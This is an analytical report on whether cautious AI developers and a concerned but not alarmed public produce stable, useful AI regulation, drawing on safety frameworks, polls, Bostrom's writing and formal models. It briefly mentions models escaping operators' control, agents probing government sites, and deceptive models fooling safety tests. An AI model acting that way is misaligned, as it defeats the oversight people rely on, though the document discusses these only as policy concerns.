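# Cautious AI Developers and an Uneasy Public: Does the Combination Produce Stable, Useful Regulation?

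## The claim and how it can be tested

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) includes the laws, official orders and company policies that limit how developers build and release AI systems. Much of the debate about it concerns catastrophic risks, such as a highly capable model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks on its own, or escaping its operators' control. Governments can respond too weakly or too harshly, depending partly on developers and partly on voters.

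One claim is that AI regulation goes best when the leading developers take the risks seriously enough to accept limits and the public is concerned but not alarmed. The argument is that politicians then have both a reason to act and time to think. The philosopher Nick Bostrom voiced an early version in a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, and the interviewer called this middle condition a "Goldilocks level of fear".

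The claim is that the combination of cautious developers and an uneasy public produces useful limits on AI, and that this combination lasts. These two parts need separate tests because either could be true without the other. A period of good lawmaking might end with the next scandal, or a comfortable arrangement between careful companies and mildly worried voters might continue for years and produce few useful limits.

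### Developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines the term more precisely as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

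Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy that ties stated levels of model capability to stated safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of such policies as "if-then commitments", under which the company takes a certain step if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical case, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

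Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organization that evaluates AI models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites METR's finding that nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's release and eight set conditions for halting its development. A quarter of the written policies therefore set no conditions for halting a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that many of the measures are voluntary and that the risk thresholds are often implicit and not based on measurable evidence of harm.

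A framework is therefore weak evidence of what a company believes. In this report, risk-awareness means the extent to which a developer's leaders and staff believe their models could cause catastrophe and act on that belief even when doing so is against their own interests.

### Brakes, from weakest to strongest

A brake is anything that delays, limits or sets conditions on AI development or release, whether voluntary or required by law. The ranking below is based on how hard each brake is for the developer to remove, not on how much work it stops on a given day, since a voluntary pause can stop more work than a statute does.

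The weakest restraint is a pause that a company imposes on itself. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The company admitted to "great cost and delays". Another pause came soon afterward, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts as the second in three months. OpenAI alone decided when to start again. A company may also restrain itself partly to head off a law, a practice known as forestalling.

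Next are disclosure duties, such as those in SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The company chooses its own thresholds and may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to violate its framework unnoticed, but does much less to stop it from weakening the framework.

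With compulsory testing, outsiders examine the model. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But testing can find a danger without giving the government the power to act on it. A Senate draft from the same month went further and would have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft also included preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, so it could have added one restriction while removing others.

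While a blocking power lets a release go ahead unless officials object, licensing makes it wait until they agree, as a new drug in the United States waits for approval from the Food and Drug Administration. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) summarizes an early Monmouth survey in which 55% of Americans favored a federal agency that would regulate AI in that way. A ban, at the top of the scale, forbids a class of systems whatever evidence of safety the developer can offer.

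Some restrictions do not fit on this scale. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's newly released model Fable 5 suspended within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Officials needed no new statute. An agency that already has the power can take strong action without any build-up of public pressure.

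### When a brake is useful

Regulation is useful if it reduces a serious risk enough to outweigh the benefits lost. It overshoots if it restricts AI more than the risk warrants, and undershoots if it restricts AI less than that.

Overshoot is easy to define but hard to measure. In a hypothetical case, a testing rule lowers the chance of a severe accident from 2% to 1%, and the delay it causes costs $1 billion in lost benefits. If the accident would do $20 billion of damage, the rule saves $200 million on average, less than the delay costs, so it is a case of overshoot. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the same rule saves $10 billion on average and is useful. Two people can therefore agree on how much the rule reduces risk and what the delay costs, but disagree on whether it is useful because they disagree about the size of a disaster that has not happened.

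People who expect AI to be overregulated often argue from the record of other industries. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, finds it hard to name any technology that society clearly underregulates, and infers that pressure for more AI rules will probably lead to too many. This is a reason to check each brake for harms, though AI may not resemble the technologies he considered. In practice, the question has to be split into smaller ones: whether the brake changed what a developer did, whether that change affected a serious risk or a minor one, and what people lost by it.

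### Opinion, salience and action

Polls about AI measure different things, and commentary often conflates the results. Opinion is what people think of AI, salience is how high it ranks among the things they care about, and action is whether they vote, give money or spend time because of it.

Americans are uneasy about AI. In June 2026, 52% told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) let people choose several words to describe their feelings about AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned".

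Two polls from almost the same week give very different pictures of how salient AI is to voters. In a Fox News poll published on May 28, 2026, nearly eight in ten registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The next day, the magazine The Argument began polling 3,008 registered voters, and only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). These results are compatible. Most people call AI regulation urgent when asked about it alone, but few choose AI when they have to rank it against other issues.

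In The Argument's poll, about 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that people who expected extinction were hardly any more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority. At the midterm elections that November, most voters put other issues first. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to the AP Voter Poll covered by PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

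Research on climate opinion offers a model for studying public action. *Global Warming's Six Americas* sorts the American public into groups, two of which accept that warming is a threat. The "Alarmed" are the most worried and the most likely to act. The "Concerned" also worry, but they see the threat as less serious and are less motivated to act.

The same line separates unease from alarm when applied to a whole public instead of to individuals. Unease is widespread concern that shows in polls but leads few people to change how they vote or spend their money or time. Alarm is concern strong enough that many people act on it and politicians fear ignoring it. There is no set percentage at which unease becomes alarm. Neither term implies a judgment about who is right, since alarm would be a sensible response to a large and near danger.

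### What "stable" means

A balance is stable, in the sense used here, if it tends to return after a disturbance. Having lasted so far is not enough. An empty rocking chair is stable because it settles back where it was after someone bumps it. A coin standing on its edge may stay up all afternoon, but it is not stable, because it would fall if someone knocked the table.

Pew Research Center's figures show how easily undisturbed opinion can be mistaken for stable opinion. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 (under a slightly different wording) and 38% in December 2022. It reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The only large movement in the series, the 14-point rise in the months after ChatGPT appeared, never reversed, so the series has no example of opinion returning to an earlier level after a shift. Opinion may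 have settled at a new level, or nothing may have pushed it hard since. The question also doesn't measure salience, so the importance people attach to AI could vary widely while these figures stay flat.

The balance can correct itself only if something counteracts shifts in public concern. Rising concern might lead to better safeguards, which would make accidents rarer and calm people down. Fading concern might let safeguards weaken until a new accident revives it, but if that accident is bad enough, the correction would come too late to be useful. Laws can also persist when concern changes. SB 53 stays in force whether or not Californians keep worrying, so it can go on restraining developers after the concern that produced it has faded.

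### The combinations, and the ways out of the middle

The table crosses developers' risk-awareness with public concern. Its entries are expectations to check against the evidence.

| Developers' risk-awareness | Low public concern | Unease | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Hardly any brakes before a serious accident | Popular bills that stall under industry opposition | Hasty laws, written against the developers and without their knowledge |
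| **Moderate** | Voluntary frameworks that loosen under competition | The claim's middle case: modest rules that developers accept and officials have time to design | Fast, strict rules, with developers bargaining over the terms |
| **High** | Developers who pause alone or ask for rules that nobody passes | Strong requests from developers, moderate laws in reply | Licensing or a ban within reach, with overshoot the main danger |

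AI developers are not all equally cautious. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of seven experts grade nine developers in mid-2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades measure practices, many of them known only from what companies publish, and the evidence stops in early June, before OpenAI's August pause. Still, the spread is wide. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that when one company adopts weaker conditions, its rivals come under pressure to match them, so the least cautious serious competitor may matter more than the industry average.

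There are four ways out of the middle cell. Developers can grow complacent. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Their leaders may be as worried as before, but risk-awareness includes making some sacrifice to act on that worry, so weakening or dropping the pledges counts as a decline in risk-awareness. Developers can also become so frightened by what they see in their own laboratories that they stop work or call for far stricter rules than voters had in mind.

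The public can lose interest, either because other problems are more pressing or because a new law makes people think someone has dealt with this one. It can also panic, most likely after a warning event, meaning an accident, disclosure or resignation that suddenly draws attention to a risk. Solender noted in September 2026 that the parties in Congress most often cooperate during crises. Days earlier, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken publicly about existential risks from their companies' products.

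These movements are connected, so a disturbance among developers may well spread to the public, or the reverse. When a frightened employee resigns and speaks out, that is a warning event, and an executive's reassurances can calm both colleagues and voters.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can work out by argument what would have to be true for the claim to hold, but not how large any of the effects are. They can also build mathematical models of how developers, voters and regulators respond to one another, and use them to check whether a balance would correct itself under given assumptions. However, they have to guess most of the quantities in these models.

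Earlier technologies offer complete sequences of promise, accident, reaction and aftermath, which AI mostly lacks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a cross-country study of what citizens want from AI regulation, compares AI with nuclear energy, where views on regulation have proved very sensitive to perceived risks and prominent events. Such comparisons are prone to selection bias, because famous cases tend to be ones where something went wrong, and a technology that officials regulated quietly and well leaves less of a record.

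Surveys measure opinion well, salience tolerably and action poorly, since people predict their own behavior badly. Survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups, can show that a message changed people's minds, but they usually measure the change only minutes later. Neither method shows whether public concern affects what governments do. Stein-Perlman argued in February 2023 that the public already cared enough, and that the main difficulty was helping the relevant actors understand the problem and act well. If that is right, public concern could rise or fall a good deal without changing the quality of the rules.

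Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, but a company may pause for several reasons at once: fear of catastrophe, an ordinary security problem, concern for its reputation and a wish to forestall a law. The text of a law shows what legislators were willing to demand, but not whether the law made anyone safer. For SB 53, the effect on safety largely can't be judged yet, because California's first public summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027.

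The jump in alarm in autumn 2026 comes closest to a direct test of stability, because it put strong pressure on a real balance. It can show how developers, voters and legislators reacted in the first weeks, but it would take longer to see whether alarm subsided into unease or led to a lasting change.

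## The argument over how much concern is enough

The "Goldilocks" phrase comes from a 2023 interview with Nick Bostrom. He believed there was a best level of public concern about AI, but he was much less confident that concern would stop at that level.

### Bostrom's argument in 2023

Bostrom told UnHerd that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, because he thought a really great future required superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He also thought the transition would be dangerous. In November 2023 he thought the best level of concern was slightly higher than the level at the time.

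*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a fuller transcript, in which Bostrom extended the past year's change in public and official attitudes over three more years and arrived at something close to a permanent ban. He wanted concern to reach the best level and stop, but it was rising quickly, and he compared it to a "big wrecking ball" that nobody can steer precisely. People move in herds, he said, and a stampede of criticism could make it impossible to say anything positive about AI. Governments could then use existing AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship to maintain that orthodoxy. He thought this "permafrost", in which nobody ever develops advanced AI, was unlikely, though less unlikely than a year before.

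Bostrom also feared a permanent ban because of the order in which technologies might arrive. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, then AI, humanity has to survive three separate dangers. If AI comes first and goes well, it could help contain the other two. Assuming, for illustration, that each technology carries a 10% risk and that AI would remove the other two risks, the total falls from about 27% to 10%. Mowshowitz accepted the logic but expected AI to make biological and other dangers worse until it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point where it matches people across most intellectual work. One of his readers added that other defenses against pandemics and nanotechnology exist, such as colonies in space, so the argument should count only the protection AI adds to them.

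Bostrom wanted public concern to settle at a moderate level, but his premises make that unlikely. If concern is just below its best level, rising fast and hard to steer, it will probably go past that level. The weakest step is assuming that the rise will continue. In Pew Research Center's surveys, opinion had already leveled off by August 2023, three months before the interview, and no permanent ban followed. The issue could still suddenly gain public attention, however.

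### Which mistake is worse

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, agreed with more of this than his employer's reputation might suggest. He had written in 2022 that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history. But he disagreed about the odds, and wrote in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz that underreaction was "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". He wondered whether Bostrom thought hardware and software were easy to regulate, or that the danger from superintelligence was fairly low.

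Bensinger also distinguished between two ways a society could be too cautious. It might take far too long to build AGI, or it might never build it. He regarded only the second as a catastrophe comparable to losing control of AI. When people asked him to describe realistic futures in which humanity survives, he usually included some overreaction because he didn't expect any society to get the amount of caution exactly right.

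It therefore matters whether a long delay would become permanent. Another of Mowshowitz's readers argued that a society that becomes too cautious has a thousand years to correct itself, while one that loses control of AI has no second chance. Bostrom had already answered this point in the interview, saying that civilization is unlikely to stay on track for a thousand years. Mowshowitz doubted that fear could lock a society into one policy for that long. He put the chance that humanity never builds AGI between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not too hard to build and that no other disaster intervenes for a few decades.

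Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes two ways a temporary ban could become permanent. First, a government might procrastinate each time the date for launching AGI came round, like a swimmer balking at the edge of cold water. Second, even without procrastination, the people in charge at any given time will tend to be neither very old nor very sick, so they will personally have decades to spare, and so will their successors. But Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing. A ban in one country is therefore much easier to reverse than a strictly enforced global one, and Bostrom's worst case requires a degree of international cooperation that Bensinger and Mowshowitz thought very hard to achieve.

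### A worked example

The best level of concern depends on how dangerous AI is and on whether a ban would be permanent, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a permanent ban would do 50, through lost cures, wealth and protection from other risks. A ban that a later government lifts would do only 5.

Public concern can be mild, moderate or strong:

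- Mild concern leads to weak rules that leave 80% of the catastrophic risk in place, with a 1% chance of a ban.
- Moderate concern leaves 50% of the risk, with a 5% chance of a ban.
- Strong concern leaves 20% of the risk, with a 30% chance of a ban.

The expected loss is the remaining chance of catastrophe times 100, plus the chance of a ban times the loss from a ban. If the chance of catastrophe without any rules is 10% and a ban would be permanent, the expected loss under moderate concern is 7.5, with 5 from catastrophe (0.10 × 0.50 × 100) and 2.5 from a ban (0.05 × 50). The lowest expected loss in each row is in bold.

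| Chance of catastrophe without rules | Type of ban | Mild concern | Moderate concern | Strong concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Permanent | **2.10** | 3.50 | 15.40 |
| 10% | Permanent | 8.50 | **7.50** | 17.00 |
| 50% | Permanent | 40.50 | 27.50 | **25.00** |
| 2% | Reversible | 1.65 | **1.25** | 1.90 |
| 10% | Reversible | 8.05 | 5.25 | **3.50** |
| 50% | Reversible | 40.05 | 25.25 | **11.50** |

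Moderate public concern is best only when the risk falls within a certain range. If a ban would be permanent, that range is from about 7% to about 42%. A reversible ban does a tenth as much harm, which lowers the range to between about 0.7% and about 4%. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore disagree about whether the public should be uneasy or alarmed, only because one expects a ban to last forever and the other expects it to last until the next change of government.

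### What waiting costs

By 2026 Bostrom was giving much more weight to the years of life that delay would take from people already alive. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

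The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33%.

The choice is also rarely between now and never, so Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, t*, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives no delay at all if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, about nine years if it cuts it by 10% a year, about four years at 50%, and less than two years at 90%. If research makes hardly any progress, waiting achieves little and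 people die in the meantime. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom openly limits these results to the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for later work. His 2003 paper showed that if possible future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. The 2026 model shows that someone who cares mainly about living people, and expects enormous medical benefits, should accept a surprisingly high risk. It is not evidence that AI has become safer or that voters worry too much about it.

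Bostrom favors a late pause in many of the cases he models. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore thinks a pause of months or a few years at that stage would improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier, a view he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version of the model where safety tests reveal how dangerous the system is, he finds that launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they don't is better than fixing a launch date in advance. He notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

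Bostrom also thinks the origin of a pause affects its length. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead over competitors on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He sees more risk that a government moratorium would last too long, especially if it came from a mass movement that stigmatizes superintelligence rather than from officials' technical judgment. This is close to the claim's middle case, with careful developers and a government that is free to deliberate. But he also says that any lead is currently only a few months, which limits how much a developer can do alone.

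### Better responses need less concern

How good the rules are depends on more than fear. Mowshowitz argued in his reply to Bostrom that the ideal level of concern falls as the quality of the response rises. People have less to fear when society is likely to handle AI well, and a well-aimed precaution takes less political pressure to adopt than a blunt one that gives the same protection.

In the worked example, if better-designed rules meant that moderate concern left only 25% of the risk in place instead of 50%, strong concern would no longer be the best choice at any level of risk when a ban is permanent. With a reversible ban, it would be best only above a risk of 25%. Experts may therefore do more to make alarm unnecessary by improving a testing rule than by telling the public to calm down.

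Mowshowitz wasn't optimistic about getting such rules. He pointed out that nobody yet knew how to stop AI development even bluntly, let alone how to restrain only the dangerous part. If blunt measures were the only ones available, he would use them. He said he would accept some risk of extinction rather than never have AGI, and put that risk above 2% but far below 50%. He also expected that in most futures where humanity survives, he would at some point complain that AI regulation had gone too far.

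Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, predicted that society would overreact and underreact at the same time, taking dramatic steps that help little while failing to take simple ones that would help a lot. In his words, "There isn't just a single big dial labelled 'reaction'". If he is right, strong concern could raise the chance of a ban to 30% and still leave half of the catastrophic risk in place. It would then be worse than moderate concern at every level of risk in the example.

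Events have given his forecast some support. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 entirely, while SB 53 still lets every large developer choose its own risk thresholds. These measures can't both be placed on a single scale from too little regulation to too much.

People also worry about different things. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that many Americans aren't convinced they will be among the winners from AI, given the last 20 years of technology. Someone with that worry may well want protection against layoffs or a tax on data centers. Bostrom thinks such measures would slow AI a little, but they don't involve testing whether a model can help make a weapon. He also warns that a campaign for a pause could end in "safety theater", with paperwork that delays useful products without addressing the serious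 dangers. Mowshowitz and Miles largely agree with him on this point.

More attention could make the rules worse. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that drawing attention to AI catastrophe would make it a partisan issue, and that quiet deals between the parties on points where they already agree would work better. Another commenter suggested that the parties might instead compete to avoid looking "soft on AI". The first view supports the claim that unease is better than alarm, because unease leaves legislators room to bargain in private. But it holds only if they will bother to bargain over something few voters rank highly.

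### Whether society reacts without a push

Matthew Barnett argued in late 2023 that governments would regulate AI substantially even if people who worried about catastrophe didn't campaign for it. He disputed an assumption he saw in many stories about AI disaster, that few others would notice the danger. By then President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on AI, Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, although AI had done little harm. Barnett attributed this response more to impressive language models than to activists.

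He expected it to continue because AI would improve visibly over years, people would plan ahead and often listen to experts, and people naturally care about not being killed by machines. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. So he wanted campaigners to spend less effort on making regulation happen and more on making it good. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as a warning. It made breaking digital locks illegal even when the copying itself was lawful, and some critics blame it for discouraging research on cryptography.

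Barnett faced two main objections. The first was that advanced AI may be too difficult to control with any ordinary amount of regulation. Barnett saw no strong evidence for that. The second was that regulators would miss the hardest part of the problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Barnett that he didn't expect governments to adopt tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool. Barnett replied that researchers would demonstrate such failures in the laboratory and that regulators would adapt as the evidence grew.

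Three years later, Barnett looks right about the attention AI would get, but less right about what that attention would achieve. Unease about AI is widespread, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. SB 53 does restrain developers, but it falls well short of the tests for deception that Barnett predicted. His deadline is still eight years away, however. Campaigners kept pushing throughout, so it is impossible to say how much of this would have happened without them.

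In 2023 some people who worked on AI risk worried instead that their warnings had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was still decades away, the public would hear that extinction might be near, see years of useful products, and stop listening just as the danger became real. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes two versions of this problem. Governments might pause AI development too soon, decide that the pause was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help. Or they might ignore calls for a pause, and when nothing terrible happened, its advocates would lose credibility.

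One answer is that AI would keep doing remarkable things even if it developed slowly, so earlier warnings would not look foolish. The counterargument is that people would mostly notice the benefits. Public concern has not fallen, so the warnings don't seem to have worn out so far. But this is a weak test, because the worry was about slow progress and AI has advanced very quickly. The argument about timing also continues. In November 2026, Patel (2026) introduced *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

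### Where the disagreement lies

The most obvious source of disagreement is the probability of catastrophe, and high estimates are now hard to dismiss as outsiders' views. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. In the worked example, a probability that high makes strong concern the best choice even if a ban would be permanent, but few voters act as though they believe the risk is anywhere near that high.

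The speed of AI development matters separately from the size of the risk. The regulators Barnett describes need years to learn. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nothing slows development. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to demand a serious plan, so for some decisions the experts' disagreements with each other matter less than their differences with everyone else.

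The remaining disagreements are about politics and values. Bostrom fears that a ban could become permanent, while Mowshowitz expects AI to be difficult to stop at all. Mowshowitz and Miles doubt that public concern will produce rules aimed at the right dangers. If they are right, the amount of concern is a poor guide to how useful the rules will be. People who give great weight to future generations can accept a long delay that would seem very harmful to someone thinking mainly of the sick and elderly today.

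These writers say little about whether a middle level of concern would be stable. Barnett comes closest to describing a force that would correct mistakes, since he expects rules to tighten as evidence of danger accumulates. That would help if the rules were too weak and the evidence arrived before a catastrophe. But it is no reason to expect governments to loosen the rules if the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared.

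## What formal models predict

Barnett did not explain what would loosen AI rules that turned out to be too strict. Formal models use equations to describe how people respond to one another, so anyone who writes one has to settle such questions explicitly. Most of the models relevant to AI regulation come from research on pollution, public spending and the rise and fall of political issues. Some predict a balance that corrects itself, while others predict a long calm and then a jump, or a slide toward unsafe products.

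### How firms forestall a law

To get a new law, people have to work out what it would do for them, find others who agree and put pressure on politicians. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled firms that take advantage of this by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign for a law is no longer worth the effort.

In one model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees their choice and decides whether to organize. If it does, the two sides lobby against each other over how much more the government will demand. The firms then produce and sell their goods under whatever limits apply.

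In a simplified version for AI, suppose the public values each unit of safety at 10, a law would require 8 units, and organizing a campaign for the law costs 30. The campaign is then worth 8 × 10 − 30 = 50 to the public. If firms offer 5 units without a law, people already have safety worth 50 and gain nothing by organizing. If organizing costs 60, the campaign is worth only 20, and firms can prevent it by offering 2 units. If organizing costs nothing, firms have to offer the full 8 units, and if it costs 80 or more, they don't have to offer any.

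The amount of restraint also depends on how worried people are. With organizing costs at 30, doubling the value people place on each unit of restraint from 10 to 20 raises the firms' offer from 5 units to 6.5, while halving it to 5 cuts the offer to 2. Fading concern therefore reduces restraint more than growing concern increases it, at least while the law's requirement stays at 8 units. The model has no mechanism for restoring concern after it fades.

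The public accepts 5 units instead of the 8 that a law would require, and even the law would probably be too weak. In a 1998 working version of the article, Maxwell and colleagues show that political pressure produces less pollution control than would be best for society, partly because each member of a large public leaves the lobbying to others. They still find that both sides do better with a bargain than after a political fight, provided that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. But an AI catastrophe would also harm people in other countries and future generations, who have no part in this bargain.

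The arrangement also fails if the public cannot see what firms do. Suppose firms announce 5 units of safety and deliver 2. People who believe the announcement do not organize, because they think they have safety worth 50 when they have 20. If people believe nothing that firms announce, they will organize anyway, and firms have no reason to restrain themselves. The model also assumes that voluntary restraint is binding, for example because a firm has built it into its machinery. AI safety frameworks are much less binding, because companies can rewrite them.

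Public alarm makes organizing easier because many people are already active. Up to a point, firms respond with more restraint, and to save on lobbying they may even do more than a law would require. But if organizing becomes very easy, preventing a campaign can cost firms more than fighting it, and they may abandon voluntary restraint altogether. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that government funding for consumer advocates could leave consumers worse off.

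Competition also makes it harder to forestall a law. Each firm would prefer its rivals to exercise the restraint that prevents a law, so forestalling works under a narrower range of conditions when firms cannot coordinate. The 1998 version therefore supports letting an industry agree on pollution limits without antitrust prosecution.

### The evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues' main prediction was that a greater threat of regulation produces more voluntary restraint. They tested it on 17 toxic chemicals. American factories had to report their releases of these chemicals from 1987, but no law limited the amounts. Releases still fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

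The researchers compared states, measuring the threat by membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. Pollution might itself affect how many people join such groups, so the researchers used membership levels predicted from education, income, voting and other state characteristics. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because well-educated states may have cleaner factories for unrelated reasons.

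Reporting may have made a difference too. On the day the government first published the figures, companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value. The companies whose value fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industries. But nobody collected comparable figures before 1987, so the researchers could not check whether releases were already falling.

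The evidence moderately supports the idea that companies restrain themselves when a law seems more likely. It is less helpful for AI because a factory can report its pollution in pounds, but there is no similar unit for how carefully a developer tests a model.

### The public as a thermostat

Concern comes from outside the forestalling model. In the model of Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, demand for policy responds to what the government does. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. In the same way, people call for more of a policy when there is less of it than they want, and for less when there is too much:

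demand for more regulation = preferred regulation − actual regulation.

This would supply the correction missing from Barnett's argument, since the public would push back against rules that went too far. It also means that if fewer people ask for AI regulation in polls after a law passes, the public may be satisfied rather than complacent.

Wlezien tested the idea on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991. His measure was the percentage of people who thought the government spent too little minus the percentage who thought it spent too much. For defense, each 1% rise in the money Congress approved lowered this measure by about 2.7 points, after allowing for changes in how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. For social programs, the response was only about 0.18 points, and people reacted mostly to total social spending rather than to spending on individual programs.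 He found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space.

The thermostat model seems to apply when people care about a policy and can follow it. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka say in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) that television and newspapers give people a good signal of where national policy is heading. But AI regulation has no annual figure like the defense budget, and few voters rank it as a high priority. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner apply the thermostat model to partisan issues and use different models for nonpartisan issues and for long-term cultural shifts. If AI has not become a clearly partisan issue, the thermostat model may not describe public opinion about it well.

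In Wlezien's data, people responded to Congress's budget decisions, not to the spending that followed. A widely reported AI law might therefore reduce demand for regulation even if it did little to make AI safer. The target in the thermostat model is the amount of regulation people want, which may be far from what the danger warrants.

### When the gap settles and when it grows

Suppose the gap between preferred and actual regulation is 30 points at the start of a year. Policy closes half of it during the year, while new AI capabilities make people want 15 points more regulation. The gap starts the next year at 30 points again, because 30 ÷ 2 + 15 = 30.

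This balance is stable. If a warning event raises the gap to 70, it falls to 50 the next year, then to 40 and 35, and keeps approaching 30. The public is never fully satisfied, so the model allows permanent moderate demand, much like the unease in the claim. The size of the remaining gap depends on how quickly government acts. The gap would settle at 150 if policy closed only a tenth of it each year.

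If the yearly additions keep growing, the gap never levels off. Every case in the table starts with a gap of 30 and a first-year addition of 15.

| Yearly additions | Gap after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay at 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Grow by 5 points a year | 35 | 61 | 110 |
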